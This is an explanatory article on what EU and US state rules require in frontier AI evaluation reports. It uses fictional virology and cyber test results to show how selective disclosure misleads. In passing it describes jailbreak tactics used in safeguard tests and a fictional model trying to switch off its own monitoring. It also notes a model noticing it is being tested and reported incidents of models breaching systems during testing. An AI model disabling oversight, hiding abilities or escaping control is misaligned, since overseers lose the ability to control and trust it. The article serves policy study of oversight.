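# Mandatory content requirements for frontier model evaluation reports

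## What evaluation reports contain and what can be left out

Developers of the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone do mass harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. An evaluation report is any document in which a developer reports those tests. The most familiar kind is the system card (some companies call it a model card), which the developer posts on its website when a model comes out and which can be more than a hundred pages long. People outside the company can try the finished product, but they usually can't get the unreleased versions, the test questions or the logs, so their beliefs about a model's dangers depend largely on what the developer chose to report.

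Until 2025, developers decided what their evaluation reports contained. The European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have since begun to specify the contents. How well these rules work depends on how a report can mislead, which is easiest to see by following one result from the evaluation to the published report.

### What developers test

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model near the limit of what such models can currently do. "Near the limit" is too vague for a statute, so the state laws use the amount of computation in training instead. California's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need about 116 days of uninterrupted work to reach that number. The EU instead singles out models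 with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

A dangerous-capability test measures how much a model could contribute to serious harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a summary of the EU's rulebook for these models, lists question sets, standard benchmarks, simulations and several other methods. Two of them matter especially in biology. In an uplift study, researchers give some volunteers the model and others only ordinary tools such as a search engine, then compare how far each group gets. A proxy test replaces a forbidden task with a harmless one that needs similar skills, so researchers can assess whether a model could make a pathogen without having it make one.

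A safeguard test checks whether the measures against misuse work. These measures include training the model to refuse certain requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. Testers act as attackers by rephrasing a refused request, placing it in a story or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces, and they count how often they still get harmful help.

Safeguard tests and capability tests call for different versions of the same model. A safeguard test needs the version customers will get. A capability test on that version may mostly measure its refusals, so developers often use a helpful-only version, which has had no refusal training. Even then, the score depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts, more computing time or further training. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers drew out too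 little of its ability. The Future of Life Institute notes that the EU Code requires signatories to leave a safety margin for the second possibility when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

### One biology result, from the test run to the system card

The following example and its numbers are fictional. A developer plans to release a model in June. It has promised stronger safeguards for any model that matches specialists at working out why a virology experiment failed. The test has 200 written questions, each describing a laboratory procedure that went wrong. Practising virologists average 60%, so the threshold for stronger safeguards is 60%.

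In April, while training is still going on, the team has to choose which version of the model to test. That week's saved copy comes in two variants. On a set of 200 questions, the variant with refusal training declines 140 and gets 28 of the other 60 right, for an overall score of 14%. The helpful-only variant answers all 200 and gets 94 right, or 47%. The two do about equally well on the questions they answer. A model card that gives either score for "the model" leaves unclear which variant was tested, though their scores differ by 33 percentage points. It also leaves unclear whether the April copy behaves like the model that customers get in June.

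Both runs allowed one attempt and no tools. The team now gives the helpful-only variant a search tool for published papers, some worked examples and more time to reason. It gets 126 right, or 63%, which is above the threshold. More attempts could raise the figure further. If the model answers a question correctly one time in ten, ten independent tries will include at least one right answer about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). Whether the model should get credit for that is debatable, because an attacker would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Readers can't judge this unless the report states the elicitation effort along with the percentage.

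A second AI model then grades the 200 answers against a key, and a scientist checks 20 of the grades by hand. The search tool crashed in 14 of the runs, and the script counted those as wrong answers. Excluding them raises the score from 63% to 68% (126 out of 186). With 200 questions, the 95% margin of error around 63% is about seven points either way, so the difference between the model and a specialist who scores 60% could be chance. Anyone with the logs could work this out, but the company's risk committee gets a slide with "63%" on it. If nobody saved the prompts and transcripts, even the company couldn't reconstruct what happened.

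The biology team ran four other tests that month. Three had comfortably low results. The fourth was an uplift study, in which volunteers with the model completed more steps of a harmless proxy procedure than volunteers with a search engine. The study had only 24 volunteers, and the team suspected the result was a fluke, which it may have been. The person drafting the card had two pages for biology and left the study out. A reader who knew about it might also have dismissed the result, or might have wanted a bigger study before release.

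The draft then goes to the security staff, the lawyers and the communications team. The published version reads, "Without external tools, the model scored below specialist virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting." This is accurate, since 47 is less than 60, and it even discloses something about elicitation. But it leaves the reader believing that the model fell short of the developer's threshold, when the better-equipped run had crossed it. A half-truth like this is harder to catch than a missing number because nothing looks missing.

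The developer releases the model in June. In August the developer turns on a search tool for all users and lets the model reason for longer by default, which is close to the set-up that scored 63%. Nobody reruns the test or updates the card, so the published sentence describes conditions that no longer apply to the product.

### The yardstick

Selective disclosure means reporting some evaluation results or conditions and leaving out others that would change a reader's judgement. The virology test went wrong in six ways, and these serve from here on as the yardstick for every rule and proposal:

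1. Results left out: the developer ran a test and readers never learn of it, or of its outcome.
2. Elicitation effort unstated: readers can't tell a weak model from a weak attempt.
3. Tested version unclear: readers can't match the score to a particular model, with or without its safeguards.
4. Later changes unreported: the model or its tools have moved on since the test.
5. Records too thin to check: nobody can repeat the test or re-mark it.
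6. True wording that misleads: each statement is accurate and the overall impression is wrong.

A developer could make every decision in the example in good faith, because space was short, a sample was small or the product team didn't think of a search tool as a new model. Some omissions are also clearly right. Publishing the 200 questions would spoil the test for future models, which might train on them, and could give useful material to someone who would misuse it. The state laws let developers redact published documents to protect such things as public safety and trade secrets. An omission counts as selective disclosure only if it would affect the reader's judgement.

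This standard, however, covers only what a developer knows and doesn't disclose. A company that never runs an uplift study has no result to leave out, and a strict reporting rule might, at the margin, make companies more tempted not to run one. Only a duty to test can address that problem. The EU's AI Act imposes such a duty. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists model evaluation among the four obligations the Act places on providers of the most advanced models.

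### From voluntary cards to legal duties

Reporting began as a professional practice. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short standard description of a machine-learning model that includes how well it works and for whom. Developers of large language models extended the idea to cover dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI published a system card that did so with GPT-4 in March 2023. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models, including safety evaluations to the extent that disclosing them was responsible. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. These commitments left much of the decision about what a report should contain to the companies, and no regulator could fine a company for a report that contained too little.

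California first tried to go further with SB 1047, a broader safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened an expert working group, whose report became the basis for SB 53, signed in September 2025. In SB 53, the California Legislature credited developers with making published risk frameworks an industry practice, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. The legislature named no company and cited no particular card, so the finding is better read as its reason for acting than as evidence of how bad the reports were. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the finding almost word for word.

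The same California finding calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the result seems unlikely to be very standardized. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach" and noted that it sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer must explain whether and how it assesses catastrophic risk, but it can largely decide for itself how good that explanation has to be. The state laws define catastrophic risk roughly as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

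Illinois and New York followed the same template. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws together a de facto national standard, reasoning that developers will offer their most advanced models in all three states. Each law requires a transparency report, which the developer posts on its own website when it deploys a frontier model, and each requires more of "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays the risk framework and an annual outside audit until January 2028, but gives no separate start date for the transparency report.

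In the EU, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, before they put a model on the market. Signing is optional, but a provider that declines must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

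For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the AI Act's duties on these providers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

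| Instrument | Who is covered | Date of effect | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, with the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk; the Code applies to those that sign | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | The AI Office |
| California: Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | January 1, 2026 | The public, on the developer's website |
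| New York: RAISE Act | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | January 1, 2027 | The public, on the developer's website |
| Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | As in California | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | The public, on the developer's website |

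## What the EU Code requires in a Model Report

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and to assess and reduce the risks. The article is binding law, but it is too brief to show what a report on a biology test, for example, should contain. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote, lists what goes into the Model Report that signatories send to the AI Office.

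### A voluntary route to a binding duty

A company that signs the Code gets an agreed way to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. Signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance some other way, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

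*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states at the outset that "adherence to the Code does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act. A signatory that has followed every measure therefore has a good argument that it complied, but the Commission could still find that it fell short of Article 55.

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies, which are signatories to the Code, requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could follow in December or January, but the Commission has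 confirmed only the requests. Legal experts doubt that the Act, which exempts research, covers accidents during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the episode as the first test of the new powers. No public information about the episode concerns the contents of a Model Report, so outsiders don't yet know how strictly the AI Office interprets the reporting clauses.

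For a company with worldwide turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of that turnover rather than €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. When the Commission confirmed the Code, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that observers expected signatories to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines than other companies.

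### Who has signed, and what the others must show

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories to the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Far fewer than 21 companies will file Model Reports, because the Safety and Security chapter applies only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models. Training with more than 10^25 operations normally puts a model in that class. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the US state laws.

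xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, as it had announced in July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025). It must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules, but it has made the same commitments on Model Reports as the other signatories. Meta declined to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also missing from the September list.

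A company that hasn't signed the Code doesn't have to produce a Model Report, but it still has the duties in Article 55, and the Commission expects it to explain how its own measures satisfy them. One suggested method is a gap analysis, in which the company compares its measures with the Code's and explains the differences. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026), a brief for the research centre GovAI, concludes from this guidance that the Code will serve as a benchmark even for companies that refused to sign it. That seems right, but those companies haven't committed to following the Code, so one could argue that five good evaluations, fully explained, satisfy Article 55 as well as twelve would.

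The Code's Transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which providers of general-purpose models can fill in whether or not their models carry systemic risk. The form covers facts such as a model's size, training data and energy use. It has no fields for dangerous-capability results, so the AI Office would learn nothing about the virology test from a completed form.

No official form of this kind seems to exist for Model Reports. The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce that is supposed to make companies apply the Code consistently. The taskforce's fourth meeting, on July 17, 2026, dealt with how information about real-world use could feed into risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has put an unofficial sample framework into the public domain that includes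 a part on what Model Reports contain. For now, developers mostly have to work from the wording of the Code.

### The model and its intended behaviour

Measure 7.1 first requires a high-level description of the model: its architecture, its capabilities and tendencies, how the developer trained it and on what data, and how it differs from the developer's other models. The developer also describes how people use the model and how it expects them to use it, including for work on other AI models. For example, if a company uses one model to grade another's virology answers, the grader's Model Report should mention that use.

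The report then describes the versions on the market or in use, and how their safeguards and risks differ. "Use" in the Code includes use by the developer itself, so a helpful-only version used inside the company probably counts. If the developer lists its versions here and compares their scores later in the report, as Measure 7.3 requires, the AI Office should be able to tell which version scored 14%.

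The last part of Measure 7.1 is a model specification, which is a statement of how the developer intends the model to behave. It has to contain four things:

- the principles the model should follow
- how the model should rank different kinds of principles and instructions
- topics on which it should refuse instructions
- the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that a model receives before a user types anything.

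These items are harder to write down than they sound. A company might state the principle that its model must not help anyone obtain biological weapons, but that leaves open whether the model may explain how anthrax spreads, and a strict answer and a lax one imply different risks. A full ranking of principles would be enormous. Chan counts more than 800 possible conflicts between pairs of principles in OpenAI's published specification, which has over 30 principles. (Thirty principles form 435 pairs, or 870 if "A over B" and "B over A" count separately.) One model can also have several system prompts. The chat version of xAI's Grok 4 has an instruction about partisan political questions that is absent from the version for software developers.

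Chan interprets the requirement by its purpose, which he takes to be helping the AI Office judge whether the safeguards suit the risks. On that reading, a specification must include any detail that could significantly affect systemic risk and the system prompt for each of the developer's own products that use the model, but it needs to cover only the significant conflicts. He also suggests that the AI Office could use a company's advertising to find gaps. If a company advertises that its model can work unsupervised for hours, it presumably has intentions about the model's autonomy, so a specification that states none is probably incomplete. An earlier version of Anthropic's published principles for Claude didn't address autonomy, which is relevant to the risk of losing control of a model.

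The brief isn't official guidance. Chan uses the rule's purpose to require more than the text plainly does in one place (every system prompt, where the Code has "the system prompt") and less in another (only significant conflicts). A developer's lawyers can use the same method to argue that a dull test result serves no purpose in the report. Still, the Code's recitals call for interpretation by purpose, and it is hard to see how else to apply a text this general.

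### Why the developer went ahead

Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification for treating the model's systemic risks as acceptable. The developer bases this justification on criteria it wrote itself in a separate document, its Safety and Security Framework. The Framework usually divides each risk into tiers, defined by measurable capabilities, and describes the protections required at each tier.

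The justification has to give details of the safety margin, which allows for ways the assessment could be wrong: the model may improve after the test, the testers may not have drawn out its full ability, or users may get round the safeguards. Suppose the fictional virology developer had set a margin of ten percentage points. With a threshold of 60%, it would have to treat any score above 50% as crossing the threshold. The 47% run would pass narrowly, and the 63% run would fail even without the margin. But the Code only requires a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" and sets no number. A second developer could choose a margin of three points, get a score of 55% and proceed, and its report would be just as complete as that of a developer who stopped at the same score. Measure 7.2 usefully makes the reasoning visible to the AI Office, but the developer still largely decides how much risk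 is acceptable.

The developer must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. In the virology example, nobody thought of the August search tool as a change to the model. If the team had been required in June to write "this conclusion fails if the model can search published papers", the August launch would have met a condition already on file with the regulator. Under the Code, meeting such a condition is a ground for updating the report.

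Finally, the developer describes how it decided to proceed, including whether outsiders influenced the decision.

### Which risks the report must cover

A developer could keep a bad result out of a report by deciding that the risk in question doesn't apply to its model. The Code limits this by naming four systemic risks that every signatory must identify and analyse:

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials easier or worse.
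2. Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
3. Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
4. Harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as its public summary for the EU, covers the same four risks. Signatories must also look for other risks, starting from a broad list that includes critical infrastructure, privacy and the concentration of power. The developer has much more freedom with these, since it decides which ones its model poses. The Model Report must describe how it decided.

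For each risk it identifies, the developer reports its assumptions about how people will use the model, how harm could occur, and an estimate of the harm's probability and severity. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a single word, since the Code gives "moderate" as an example of an acceptable score. A one-word estimate would be hard to prove wrong. The test results behind the estimate are better suited to scrutiny, and the Code sets stricter requirements for reporting them.

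### All results, and five random samples

Measure 7.3 requires "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks" stemming from the model. The developer must describe how it ran and scored each evaluation, what the tasks were, and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must also compare scores across model versions and test settings and, where applicable, with human performance.

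If a rule only required a company to describe its testing, the company could choose which tests to report without writing anything false. The word "all" in Measure 7.3 removes that choice. A result must be included if it would help someone understand the risk, whether or not the developer relied on it or believes it. The report must therefore include the virology team's small uplift study, where the team can also state its doubts, and both the 63% run and the 47% run. It could still include the sentence about scoring below specialists "without external tools", but that sentence would not mislead the AI Office.

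The scoring requirement has a similar but smaller effect. For example, if an AI model marked most of a test's 200 answers and the script counted 14 crashed runs as failures, the developer ought to say so when it explains its scoring. The human baseline requirement is a little weaker because it includes the words "where applicable". If a developer never measured how virologists perform, the clause doesn't clearly oblige it to do so.

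The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. A sample might be a question and the model's answer, or the full record of an agent's steps on a longer task. Developers often publish transcripts in their system cards, and a company that chooses its own examples can make a model look more capable or more harmless than it is. Random selection prevents this, and the samples let the AI Office check whether the grading was reasonable.

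Five is not many. If a fault affects a share *p* of the runs, the chance that at least one of five random samples will show it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^5. The virology figures show what this means in practice:

| Fault | Share of runs | Chance that five samples show it |
|---|---|---|
| The model with refusal training declined to answer | 140 of 200 | over 99% |
| The search tool crashed | 14 of 200 | about 30% |
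| Something rare, such as the model noticing that it is in a test | 2 of 200 | about 5% |

With five samples, a reader would almost certainly catch a developer that passed off refusals as inability, but would probably miss the crashes. For a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one run in twenty, a reader needs about 59 samples. The Code partly makes up for this by letting the AI Office ask for a sufficiently large number of further random samples. The developer must also include any individual record that materially informs the understanding of a risk, whether or not it was randomly selected. So if an agent broke into a simulated power company in one run out of a hundred, the developer would have to include the record of that run even if the random sample missed it.

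However, the developer draws the sample. The AI Office receives five transcripts and the developer's assurance that they were chosen at random, but it would need the complete set to check this.

Measure 7.3 also requires the developer to describe the access and resources that its evaluation teams had. The developer must list all its safety measures with their limitations, compare the risks with and without safeguards, and describe its security measures and the attackers they should stop. A developer may skip parts of the process if it treats a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, but it must then show in the report that the model meets the criteria for this. One criterion is that the new model scores no higher than the old one, within a negligible margin of error, on all relevant lightweight benchmarks. Small gains don't disqualify it if they add no material risk.

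### Plans for the next six months

Most evaluation reports describe past work. A Model Report must also describe, at a high level, the techniques the developer intends to use to improve the model over the next six months, how later versions may differ in abilities and tendencies, and which new safeguards the developer plans. Under the Code, this information is subject to change, so a company can revise its plans without breaking a promise. This would have been the natural place for the virology developer to mention the search tool.

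Under Measure 7.5, signatories must tell the AI Office about anything in their work that materially changes systemic risk beyond the individual model. Examples include new ways to improve models through scaling, architectures that use computing power much more efficiently, and training methods that make it easier to spread a training run over many sites. Another example is a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow, which would weaken any safeguard that depends on reading it.

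These are among the most valuable secrets a laboratory has, and no company would put them in a system card. The measure is plausible only because the report goes to a regulator with a duty of confidentiality. Even so, the developer itself decides whether a discovery is "material", and it has commercial reasons to delay that decision in ways outsiders could not easily detect.

### How much the qualifiers give away

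The chapter uses many words that seem to let developers decide how much to do. "High-level" is the least worrying of them for test results because it doesn't appear in the clauses on evaluation results, scoring or samples. It applies to the description of the model and to the plans for the next six months, where a regulator can accept a summary.

"Appropriate" is vaguer, although the Code defines an appropriate measure as one that is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a developer can't declare that whatever it did was appropriate. But the word applies to work done before the report: how many scenarios of harm the developer draws up, in how much detail, and how large a safety margin it adopts. A team that thinks of two ways to misuse a model will have less to report than a team that thinks of ten, and its shorter report could still be a complete account of what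 it did.

The Code requires signatories to run evaluations that are at least state of the art and to do some open-ended testing for unexpected results. This partly addresses the worry that a strict reporting rule could lead companies to test less. But the Code lists uplift studies, simulations and question sets only as examples of methods, so a company that fears the outcome of an uplift study may be able to run a different evaluation if it can justify the choice.

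The Code explicitly allows small firms and small mid-caps, an EU category for companies with fewer than 750 employees, to reduce the level of detail in a Model Report "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints". On a fair reading, this permits shorter descriptions but not the omission of an entire alarming result. A recital suggests that small companies may also be exempt from some reporting commitments altogether. The weakness of this concession is that headcount is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded company with 200 employees can rent enough chips to train a frontier model, and the AI Office might want more detail from that company than from any other.

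The gap that looks easiest to exploit is that the Code does not specify what counts as a single evaluation. Its glossary defines a model evaluation as a "systemic risk assessment technique", which could mean one test or a whole battery. A developer with twelve cyber tests must provide at least 60 random samples if each test counts as an evaluation, but only five if it groups them as one "cyber suite". Grouping them would mainly reduce the number of transcripts it has to show, because it would still have to give all the results and describe the tests and tasks. The AI Office could close the gap with a one-sentence clarification.

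### Twelve cyber evaluations, seven reported

How broad is "relevant"? Another fictional developer ran twelve cybersecurity evaluations and wants to report seven, all of which had reassuring results. It has a plausible reason for leaving out each of the other five.

| Evaluation left out | Result | The developer's reason | Does it belong in the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a simulated company network | Full takeover in 2 of 10 attempts | The network had no defenders | Yes |
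| Question set on hacking techniques | 97% correct | Older models also score near the top | Yes, briefly |
| Exploit-writing test, first run | 12%, against 41% in a later run that is among the seven | A broken tool spoiled the first run | Probably not |
| Quick automated check halfway through training | 18% | Later tests replaced it | Probably not |
| Count of security flaws in code written for customers | Flaws in 9% of programs | It measures code quality, not attacks | No |

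The network attack is the easy case. The result is relevant because real networks with poor defences exist and cyber offence is one of the four named risks. The test had no defender, which is a good reason to read the result with caution, and the developer should say so in the report. The developer should probably also include the records of the two successful attempts, even if the random draw does not pick them, because they show what the model can do.

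Whether the Model Report must include the 97% score is less obvious. The developer is right that a test every recent model passes can't rank them. But the score shows that the model has the knowledge, so it isn't reassuring, and a regulator would want to know that one of the twelve tests had stopped being useful. The developer's best argument is the principle of proportionality in the Code's recitals, under which the level of detail in reporting should match the risk. That principle supports cutting the result to one line, but not omitting it.

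Whether the spoiled run is relevant depends largely on the direction of the error. Here the fault lowered the score to 12%, and the developer is reporting the higher figure, 41%, from the repaired test, so leaving out the 12% hides nothing. If the first run had instead given 41%, and someone had then looked for a fault, found one, and got a reassuring 12% on the second run, both runs would be relevant. The fault might be real, but people search harder for faults in results they dislike, and a reader who sees only the second figure can't judge whether that happened.

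The halfway check is one of the lighter tests that the Code calls for at set points during training. These tests needn't meet the full standard of rigour, but they are still model evaluations, so the "all results" clause covers them. This one adds little because the finished model scored higher on a better test. Developers must carry out a full assessment before release, but they needn't repeat earlier work that still holds, and it would be odd if the report had to be more repetitive than the assessment. The check would matter a great deal if the half-trained model had scored higher than the finished one, because the drop could mean that later training had removed a dangerous skill or that the model had started to hide it.

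The remaining item, the count of flaws in customers' code, concerns product quality, so the developer can leave it out here. It could become relevant if the developer expected the model to write software for power stations.

The Code therefore requires this developer to report at least nine evaluations: the seven it wants to include, the network attack and the question set. With five samples each, that makes 45 transcripts. A cautious company would also add a line about each of the spoiled run and the halfway check, because explaining a harmless omission in advance is easier than explaining it to an investigator.

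The AI Office might not notice what is missing. It has the developer's Framework, which must describe the points in development at which lighter tests take place, so it might notice an absent halfway check. Signatories must also keep a detailed description of their evaluations and provide it on request. That description includes the network attack evaluation, but unless the AI Office asks for it, it can't distinguish the report from one by a company that ran only seven evaluations.

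## What California, New York and Illinois require in a transparency report

The transparency report that the three US states require can be much shorter than the EU's Model Report. California listed the required contents in section 22757.12(c) of SB 53, and New York and Illinois copied the list almost word for word.

### Seven facts and four summaries

Every frontier developer has to publish seven facts when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one:

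1. the address of the developer's website
2. a way for people to contact the developer
3. the model's release date
4. the languages the model supports
5. the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
6. its intended uses
7. any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

None of these concerns testing. A start-up with $300 million in revenue could train a model with more than 10^26 operations, publish all seven facts, and never disclose whether it had tested the model. SB 53 also sets no penalty for a company of this size that publishes nothing, because its penalty clause covers only large developers.

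Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must add summaries of four things:

1. the assessments of catastrophic risk they carried out under their frontier AI framework
2. the results of those assessments
3. the extent to which outside evaluators took part
4. the other steps they took to follow the framework for this model.

The words "under their frontier AI framework" matter because the developer writes the framework. The California Legislature listed ten topics the framework must address, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but left the choice of thresholds and tests to the developer. If a biology team runs a volunteer study that the framework doesn't mention, the developer can argue that the study is research and doesn't belong in the report. That argument would fail under the EU Code, where the only criterion is whether a result is relevant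 to understanding the risk.

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the report further. Besides the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, it requires one of three kinds of incident: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user. A model that helps a hacker who directs each step doesn't clearly fit any of these. Of the twelve cyber evaluations in the earlier example, the attack on a simulated company network probably counts, but the question set on hacking techniques may not. Harmful manipulation, one of the EU's four named risks, isn't on the list.

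A model that a company uses only internally needs no transparency report, however capable it is, because "deploy" means making the model available to a third party. (Large developers send the state separate, confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.)

The law deems a developer compliant if its system card contains the required information, so the four summaries could be a few paragraphs in a 150-page card rather than a separate document. Under SB 53, developers are also "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices". A developer can therefore comply while disclosing less than the best of its competitors do.

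### Two reports on the same tests

SB 53 doesn't define "summary" or set a minimum length. To see how much this leaves to the developer, suppose that the fictional virology developer handles its results better this time. It treats the 63% score as crossing its threshold, adds safeguards, and then releases the model. It has also tested for cyberattacks and loss of control, and it has hired an outside firm. Alongside the seven facts, it could publish this:

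> Under our framework, we assessed the model for catastrophic risks from biological and other weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control. With our safeguards in place, the risk in each category was within our limits for release. An outside firm took part in the biology assessment. Our risk committee reviewed the results and approved the release.

Or it could publish this:

> We tested the version without refusal training on 200 questions about failed virology experiments. It got 47% right without tools, and 63% with a search tool and more time to reason. The search tool crashed in 14 runs, which we counted as wrong. Practising virologists average 60%, which is our threshold for stronger safeguards, so we treated the model as having crossed it. In a study with 24 volunteers, those using the model completed more steps of a harmless laboratory procedure than those using a search engine,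 but the study was too small to show whether the model made the difference. Three other biology tests gave low scores. In a cyberattack test, the model, acting alone, took over a simulated company network without defenders in 2 of 10 attempts. In a test for loss of control, it tried to switch off its own monitoring in 3 of 500 office tasks. One outside firm, which we paid, spent four days testing our biology safeguards on the release version and got past them on the second day. We fixed the weakness, but the firm had no time to test the fix. We also added a filter that blocks detailed virology help. Our risk committee approved the release by four votes to one. We plan to add a search tool in August and will repeat the virology test before then.

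Both reports are true, and both have something under each of the four headings. But the short one omits that the model outscored practising virologists and that a search tool made the difference. It also leaves out the volunteer study, the two network takeovers, the attempts to switch off monitoring, the dissenting vote and the plan for August. It mentions the outside firm, which sounds reassuring, but not that the firm defeated the safeguards in two days and never tested the repair.

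Judged against the six omissions, the short report leaves out the results, the elicitation effort and the tested version. It contains nothing that anyone could check. Whether it is also misleading is a question for the separate ban on misleading statements.

California's attorney general could argue that the short report doesn't comply with SB 53. The law requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and its findings call for "timely and accurate information". The report's sentence about limits for release is also more of a verdict than a summary of results. The developer could reply that the legislature asked for summaries, knew that fuller reports existed, and chose only to encourage them. The developer probably has the better argument on length, but it is taking a risk on results, which it could easily reduce by adding "The model crossed our biology threshold."

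### How New York came to copy California

New York's first frontier AI law, the 2025 version of the RAISE Act, was the state's own design and would have taken effect 90 days after enactment. It included a duty to keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. Bill S8828, which the governor signed in March 2026, repealed that text in full and replaced it with a new article. The new article has the same seven facts and four summaries as California's law, in the same order.

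New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, whereas California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A more detailed framework could indirectly improve the transparency report, because the report's four summaries depend on what the framework commits the developer to do. New York also dropped California's clause encouraging fuller disclosure, which makes no practical difference.

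The more important change is a new office within the Department of Financial Services, New York's regulator of banks and insurers. The office can adopt rules to implement the act, and it "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if these would help safety and transparency. This is the only way an agency in the three states might add to the report's required contents without a new statute. But a developer could argue that a power to consider requirements isn't a power to impose them, and the act's examples (information after an incident, plans and protocols, copies of frameworks) don't include test results. In California, the Department of Technology will review the state's law every year from 2027, but its task is to recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, not to the report's contents.

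### What Illinois added

The Illinois House passed the state's law by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Daily Herald reported that Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026 and complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass something similar.

The enrolled text, the version both chambers passed, contains the same seven facts and four summaries, but also requires the summaries to be in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". The Illinois General Assembly specified no data fields, though a common set would let a researcher quickly compare scores across dozens of models. The short report above would be no more informative if published as a data file.

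The format rule may still cause some trouble for developers that rely on a system card. In Illinois, a system card that contains the required information satisfies the paragraphs on the seven facts and the four summaries. That exemption doesn't cover the format rule, which is in a separate paragraph, so a developer that posts only a PDF should probably post a data file as well.

In 2027, Illinois will require transparency reports but not yet the frameworks that the summaries in those reports depend on. This won't matter for most large developers, because they already have a framework for California, and Illinois defines a framework broadly enough to include it.

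| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the four summaries | No rule | No rule | Machine-readable |
| Fuller disclosure | Encouraged | Not mentioned | Encouraged |
| Agency that may be able to add to the contents | None | Office in the Department of Financial Services | None |
| Separate filing on the company's owners, offices and contacts | None | Every two years | Every year |
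| Maximum penalty for a missing or deficient report | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue over the report | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
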